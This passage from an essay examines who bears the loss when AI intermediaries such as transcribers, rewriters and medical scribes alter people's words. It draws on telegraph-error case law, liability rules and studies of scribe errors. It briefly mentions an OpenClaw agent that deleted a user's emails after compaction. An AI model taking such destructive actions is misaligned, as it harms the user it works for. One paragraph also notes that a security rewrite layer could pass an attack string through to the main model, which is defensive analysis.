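If reviewers check about 3,000 randomly chosen messages and find no errors, the deployer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. Finding one error raises the required sample to about 4,750. If reviewers miss one in ten altered messages, an audit that finds no errors needs about 3,300 messages to support the same claim.

The claim covers only the average error rate. If 1% of messages are in Yoruba, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them. Finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate for Yoruba is below about 10%. To make the same claim for Yoruba, a deployer needs 3,000 Yoruba messages. The sample also has to come from all messages, not just those that a checker flagged or a customer complained about.

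### Guarantees by construction

An audit gives an upper limit on an error rate, but a deployer can also design the system so that some errors are impossible. For example, a program can replace the dose in a message with a marker such as [Q1], let the layer rewrite the message, and then put the dose back. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) protects quotations this way during paraphrasing. Its prompt requires the model to return every marker once, unchanged and in the original order.

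Models make copying errors even when instructed not to, so the deployer's program has to check the markers and reject any rewrite that breaks the rule. This guarantees that each protected field has exactly the same characters after the rewrite as before, but not that the program found every field that needed protection. The program will also preserve earlier mistakes, such as a speech recogniser writing "fifteen" when the user said a different number.

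A rewrite can also change the meaning of the text around a protected field. A layer could turn "The dose is [Q1], not [Q2]" into "The dose is not [Q1] but [Q2]", which reverses the meaning while keeping both markers intact and in order. Protecting whole sentences helps, but the surrounding text can still change what they mean. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of rewriting by language models, has the model copy one sentence exactly. Its instructions also forbid putting the sentence in quotation marks, attributing it to someone else or placing a condition before it, because "Stop the tablets" means something different after "If the rash comes back".

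Other designs have similarly narrow guarantees. If a sanitiser can only delete words, every remaining word is certain to have come from the input, but the sanitiser could still remove a "not". Keeping the user's conditions in a separate list prevents the summariser from shortening them, though the extractor that builds the list may miss some.

An intact copy of the original input lets someone establish later what the layer received. Keeping one doesn't prevent or detect errors by itself, but audits and most of the checks above are impossible without it.

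If the main model can read the original, the system can also use it whenever a rewrite fails a check. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) does this for a layer that rewrites informal claims before fact-checking. It accepts a rewrite only if entailment and similarity checks support it, and otherwise uses the original claim. Accepted rewrites may still be wrong, but false alarms do much less harm. In the example above, the system would use the users' own words in place of the 4,950 faithful rewrites that were wrongly flagged, and nobody would have to review them.

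Sending the user's original input when a rewrite fails a faithfulness check is dangerous if the rewriting layer is there for security. If the check flags the removal of an attack string as an omission, the system will discard the safe paraphrase and send the attack to the main model. A security layer should instead refuse the message or ask the user to rephrase it.

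## Who answers when an intermediary changes the words

Checks and audits can make changed messages rarer, but somebody still has to bear the loss when one gets through. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant turns "fifty milligrams" into "fifteen", a pharmacist approves the order, and the patient falls ill because the dose is too low. Any of four parties could reasonably be made to bear the loss: the patient, who chose to phone; the pharmacy, which chose and deployed the system; the company that supplied the speech recogniser; or the pharmacist. Courts faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when telegraph companies garbled business orders.

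### Telegraph errors

In the English case Henkel v Pape (1870), a customer telegraphed an order for three rifles, but the clerk sent "the" instead of "three". The seller knew from earlier correspondence that the customer might want as many as fifty, and shipped fifty. The court held that the customer had to take only three, because a telegraph clerk had authority only to send the message as written.

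Maine's highest court decided the opposite in 1887. A lumber dealer had telegraphed a Philadelphia buyer, offering 800,000 laths (thin strips of wood) at "two ten net cash", meaning $2.10 per thousand. The message arrived as "two net cash", and the buyer accepted at once. In *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co.*, Judge Emery held that the dealer had to sell at $2.00. Both sides were innocent, but the dealer had chosen to use the telegraph, while the buyer had no say in how the offer arrived and might already have resold the goods. However, a buyer with reason to suspect an error might have to investigate before acting.

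The dealer then recovered the difference, $80, from Western Union. The company relied on a condition printed on its forms, which limited what it owed to the price of the telegram unless the sender paid half as much again to have the message telegraphed back and compared. Emery held that this condition was void because the company controlled its staff and equipment and, once paid, should do whatever accurate transmission required, including the repeat. The company had also not explained the error, so the court presumed that the company was at fault.

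Seven years later, the US Supreme Court's *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Co* upheld nearly the same condition. A Philadelphia wool dealer had telegraphed an agent in Kansas in a private code, in which "bay" meant "I have bought". The agent received "buy" and bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and the dealer lost more than $20,000. He could claim at most the $1.15 he had paid for the telegram. The Court also held that a company with no way of knowing what a coded message was worth owed only the fee for sending it. The dealer could have had the message repeated for about 58 cents, or insured it at 2% of a declared value, which would have been $400 for $20,000.

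The operator who wrote "buy" may have made the same kind of error as a speech recogniser, replacing an unlikely phrase with a likely one. "Buy all kinds" is ordinary English, "bay all kinds" is not, and "a" and "u" differed by only one dot in the telegraph code. A fault on the wire could also have added the dot. Other errors can't be explained this way. In the English case *MacAndrew and Others v The Electric Telegraph Company*, a telegram ordering a ship's master to Hull mistakenly included "Southampton".

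As a compromise, the German Civil Code lets a sender cancel a declaration that a messenger or telegraph office transmitted incorrectly (section 120), but requires the sender to compensate the other party for what it lost by relying on the message, up to the value of the deal (section 122). The sender owes nothing if the other party knew or should have known about the error. Under these rules, the lath dealer could have cancelled the sale at $2.00 but would have owed the buyer for expenses such as a ship hired to collect the laths.

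### Where the comparison breaks down

A telegraph clerk's job was to copy the message, but deployers instruct many cleanup layers to reword it, which makes the reasoning in Henkel v Pape much less useful to them. If the pharmacy set up a layer to rephrase what callers say, it can hardly argue that the layer had no authority to do so. The patient can still make that argument, because they authorised no rewording and may not even know the layer exists.

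Fault is also harder to define. Anyone who compared the two telegrams could see that "buy" for "bay" was a mistake. A layer that drops a stray "well" has worked correctly, one that drops "not" has failed, and one that turns "may be" into "is" falls somewhere in between. A court would need to know which changes the deployer had allowed. Even a wrong dose might not involve a careless step. On the patient's bad line, "fifteen" was the best guess, at 75%, so the fault, if there was one, was in passing it on as if it were certain.

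Ayer's argument for holding the sender responsible also leads to a different answer here. In that case, the dealer chose the telegraph over the post. Here the patient chose to phone, but the pharmacy chose the enhancer, the recogniser and the safety rewrite. The recipient is also the pharmacy's own main model, rather than an outside buyer who trusted the message in good faith. The pharmacy is in the position of both the telegraph company and the buyer, so it has a weak claim to protection when the patient's words are garbled.

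### The case for each candidate

The best argument for holding the user responsible is that nobody else knows what the user meant. A caller can say a number as "five zero", listen to it read back and correct any mistake. Holding the user responsible is fair when the user sees the rewrite or turned on the rewriting layer, as some developers do with image prompts. The user may also be the deployer, as with the OpenClaw agent that deleted emails after compaction. But the argument fails when the rewrite is silent, because the user can't correct a change they don't see.

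Deployers have more control. They decide whether to add a layer, what instructions it gets, whether to keep the original and whether a wrong dose can reach a patient without a second check. They also handle enough messages to audit a random sample, which no single caller can do. But a small pharmacy may have bought a finished product and not know that it contains an enhancer.

Only the supplier can repair the model, and it can see errors from all its customers. The Xerox scanners altered numbers for eight years, and an office that owned one machine had little chance of working out why. The supplier's best defence is the argument that succeeded in Primrose, that a company selling general-purpose transcription cheaply doesn't know whether the next recording contains a dinner order or a prescription, and can't set its price to cover both. Western Union handled this by selling insurance by declared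 value. A transcription company could similarly charge more for medical use and accept more liability for it.

The professional who signs has expertise, a duty to the patient and the last chance to stop an error. Doctors have long answered for letters that a typist prepared from their dictation. But this argument for holding the signer responsible depends on what the professional can see when signing.

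A court can apply more than one of these. In Ayer, the buyer kept the bargain, the dealer bore the loss first, and Western Union repaid the dealer. A similar arrangement would suit the pharmacy case, with the pharmacy compensating the patient and then claiming from the supplier if the recogniser was at fault. The patient would not have to find out which of several companies changed the word. The pharmacy is better placed to do that, and can settle in its contracts who pays for what.

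### Newer rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves some of the risk to suppliers. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so a patient might have a claim against the recogniser's supplier as well as the company that built the assistant. Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude this liability, so the directive is closer to Ayer than to Primrose.

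The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not have helped either telegraph dealer. It also leaves open when a wrong word is a defect. The test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and no recogniser gets every word right. A patient would probably have a stronger case arguing that the design was defective because it presented a 75% guess as "fifteen" without marking the doubt.

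In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, what an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it for contracting. The other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This is close to Ayer's rule and its exception.

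A 2024 US health rule, as issued, required a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text was critical to a patient's rights or access to care, if accuracy was essential, or if the language was technical. This review is demanding because the translator has both texts and can read both languages. Professionals who sign the output of other AI intermediaries often have much less to check it against.

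### Medical scribes

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note, are the best current example. The clinician reads the draft and signs it. From then on, other doctors, and increasingly other software, work from the note instead of what the patient said.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were recordings, simulations and invented scenarios, so no real patients were involved. AI models searched the notes for possible errors. Each important one then went through two more checks, in which models from different companies tried to reject it. Of 5,898 possible errors, 618 remained after these checks, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of them.

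Many of the errors were silent substitutions of the kind a cleanup layer makes. A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but immediately changed to a wrist brace, and the note said the splint had been applied. Two products also described physical examinations that were impossible because the consultations were by telephone.

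The "one in three" figure comes from scribes that had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates, so it is not a general error rate. Without the invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%. It also depended heavily on how strict the reviewer was. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 27.8%, while a more lenient standard of proof found them in 96.5%. The strict figure may be too low, because two clinicians, working separately, judged all 13 of the possible errors they saw that the strict review had rejected to be genuine. But between them they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that Fox and colleagues sell AI evaluation tools, though they released their method for free.

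Results from real clinics are less alarming but still serious. In a pilot at UC Davis Health described by SmarterArticles, doctors reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found that 19 (5.3%) had errors posing a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of British GPs, included 141 who used AI scribes. Of these, 45 said errors occurred often or always, yet 78 rated the notes better than their standard ones.

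It is still uncertain whether AI scribes make more mistakes than the people they replace. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, but they cite two studies that did. One, by a vendor, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. In the other, Reddy and colleagues had raters score notes from eleven AI scribes and eighteen people, and the AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality. A scribe that makes more errors could still be worth using if it gives doctors more time with patients, but that benefit doesn't justify making the patient bear the consequences of its errors.

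### What patients noticed

*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, reports a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 personal accounts. Several patients had found errors that staff had missed. One recognised a wrong diagnosis in a summary only because they worked in healthcare, and staff then called the error a typo.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases from the watchdog. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", which left the patient with a diagnosis that the test had ruled out. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

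These accounts show what can go wrong but not how often, since people with a complaint are more likely to come forward. Patients also can't be relied on to catch errors. Nearly 90% of the people in the poll with a recent appointment were unaware of any scribe. Many of their doctors may not have used one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check the note.

In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a patient describes a triage system that summarises what people type ahead of an appointment before the clinician sees it. The patient said that details they had entered several times did not reach the GP. The GP may have overlooked them, but if the summary left them out, the GP had no way of knowing they were missing.

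### How signing moves the risk

On 29 July 2026, Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, settled which scribes it regulates in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or if it orders tests without review, but not if it only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review. The maker's stated purpose matters more than the technology, so a scribe becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even if it works exactly like an unregulated one.

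In every example the MHRA gives of an unregulated AI scribe, a clinician reviews the output. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital trusts from the MHRA and the NHS's national leadership, states that users remain responsible for checking and approving anything a scribe produces before relying on it for a patient's care. The letter also lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks trusts should consider.

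In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts. Under earlier NHS guidance, suppliers had to register their scribes as low-risk medical devices to join the approved list. The college argues that summarising is a clinical judgement because the software selects what is important enough to include. The omitted allergies and diagnoses in Fox and colleagues' study support this argument. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint from doctors and patient advocates that the ruling relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess.

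Suppliers naturally prefer to focus on the clinician. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), a clinical director at the scribe company Heidi argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Training would surely help, but the argument also suits Heidi, which supplied 86% of the scribe users in the GP survey. In its guidance, the MHRA tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first and treats warnings as the weakest protection, and "Please check this note" is little more than a warning.

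For a patient seeking compensation, the trust may matter more than the doctor who signed the note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes liability as "largely uncharted", with little case law. If nobody can establish who was at fault, or the supplier can't pay, liability may fall on the trust or GP practice, because it can't delegate its duty of care to the patient. The trust or practice can still sue the supplier, which resembles the order of payment in Ayer. The guidance tells trusts and practices to set out responsibilities in the contract. But a contract can also leave them with most of the loss if the supplier limits its liability to the subscription fee, as Western Union limited its own to $1.15.

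In the United States, clinicians are "ultimately on the hook" for errors in their notes, according to experts in Brady's *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (2026). No malpractice case about an AI scribe had become public by September 2026. In England, the law firm Mills & Reeve reported in *AVT* (August 2026) that HSSIB, the national body that investigates safety problems in healthcare, had launched an investigation.

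### Whether a signer can catch the change

A clinician who was in the consultation can catch some errors easily. After a phone call, for example, a doctor should notice a note that describes a physical examination. A wrong dose is harder to spot if it is also a normal dose, and a missing allergy is harder still, because the doctor has to remember unprompted that the patient mentioned it, perhaps at the end of a long clinic.

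Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors clinicians catch. Suppose a doctor signs 30 notes a day and 31.3% contain an error, or about nine notes. A doctor who corrected nine in ten of those would still sign about one faulty note a day. Checking each note against the recording would catch more errors, but replaying a ten-minute consultation takes up to ten minutes, which could easily cancel out the time the scribe saved.

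Software can't yet take over the job of checking notes. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues describe, language-model judges were fairly good at separating accurate notes from those with added or altered content, scoring 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 when the notes had something missing. A better method, which lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note, flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones.

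Emery's exception in Ayer is a sensible limit on the signer's responsibility. The buyer had to investigate only if something in the message or the circumstances suggested an error. By that rule, a doctor should answer for signing a note that records a physical examination when the visit took place by phone, or a diagnosis the doctor never made. A pharmacist who receives only the words "fifteen milligrams", a normal dose for a new patient, has no reason to suspect an error and should not answer for the change. If the screen also showed an old prescription for fifty, the pharmacist should have asked.

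This would also give deployers a reason to show signers more. If a deployer wants a doctor's signature to carry legal weight, it can highlight doses, allergies and negations and link each to the matching few seconds of audio. The doctor could check the riskiest parts of a note in under a minute. An approve button under a finished note gives the doctor little chance to find an error, so a signature collected that way should give the deployer little protection.

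### Records that would let a court trace the error

The operators in Primrose kept copies of what they sent and received. The copy from Brookville, Kansas, had "bay", and the copy from Ellis, the next station, had "buy", so the word had changed between those two offices. The dealer still lost the case, because the contract limited what the company owed.

A pharmacy could keep the same kind of evidence by saving the message at each stage:

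| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Original audio | What the patient said |
| Enhanced audio | Whether the enhancer changed it |
| Transcript | Whether the recogniser changed it |
| Text the main model received | Whether the safety rewrite changed it |
| Model versions, settings and instructions | Whether the system worked as its makers intended |
| The pharmacist's screen, edits and time of approval | Whether the pharmacist could have caught the error |

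Keeping only the final text would be nearly useless for tracing an error. Running the original audio through the system again is a poor substitute for the intermediate records, because many models give a different output each time and suppliers keep updating them. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of their three scribes, so they could record only the dates they produced the notes. A court investigating an error two years later could easily find that the model that made it no longer exists.

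NHS England tells organisations to design for traceability. It suggests asking suppliers how long they keep audio, transcripts and final notes, and whether the product reduces background noise or removes parts of the recording. How long suppliers keep these records matters because claims arrive late. Western Union required claims within 60 days, but a patient in England usually has three years from learning of an injury. If a supplier deletes audio after a month, the best evidence will be gone before most claims are made.

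Only 23% of people in Healthwatch England's poll would be comfortable discussing domestic abuse with a scribe in use, and keeping every recording for years is unlikely to reassure the rest. A deployer could delete most audio fairly soon and keep for longer only the few seconds that support each dose, allergy or diagnosis in the note. Those clips would not reveal errors in how the scribe recorded the rest of the conversation, including anything it left out, so the deployer should keep the full recording at least until the patient has had a chance to read the note.

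How many records deployers keep will depend partly on who loses a case when a record is missing. In *White, Washer & King v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1882), a federal court in Kansas required the sender to prove gross negligence, which is nearly impossible if the company held all the evidence and threw it away. Emery instead presumed that a company with no explanation was at fault. The EU directive is similar, because it lets a court presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. A pharmacy that deleted its record of a call would be safer under the Kansas rule than one that kept it, but under Emery's rule it would have to explain how "fifty" became "fifteen" with nothing to show the court.
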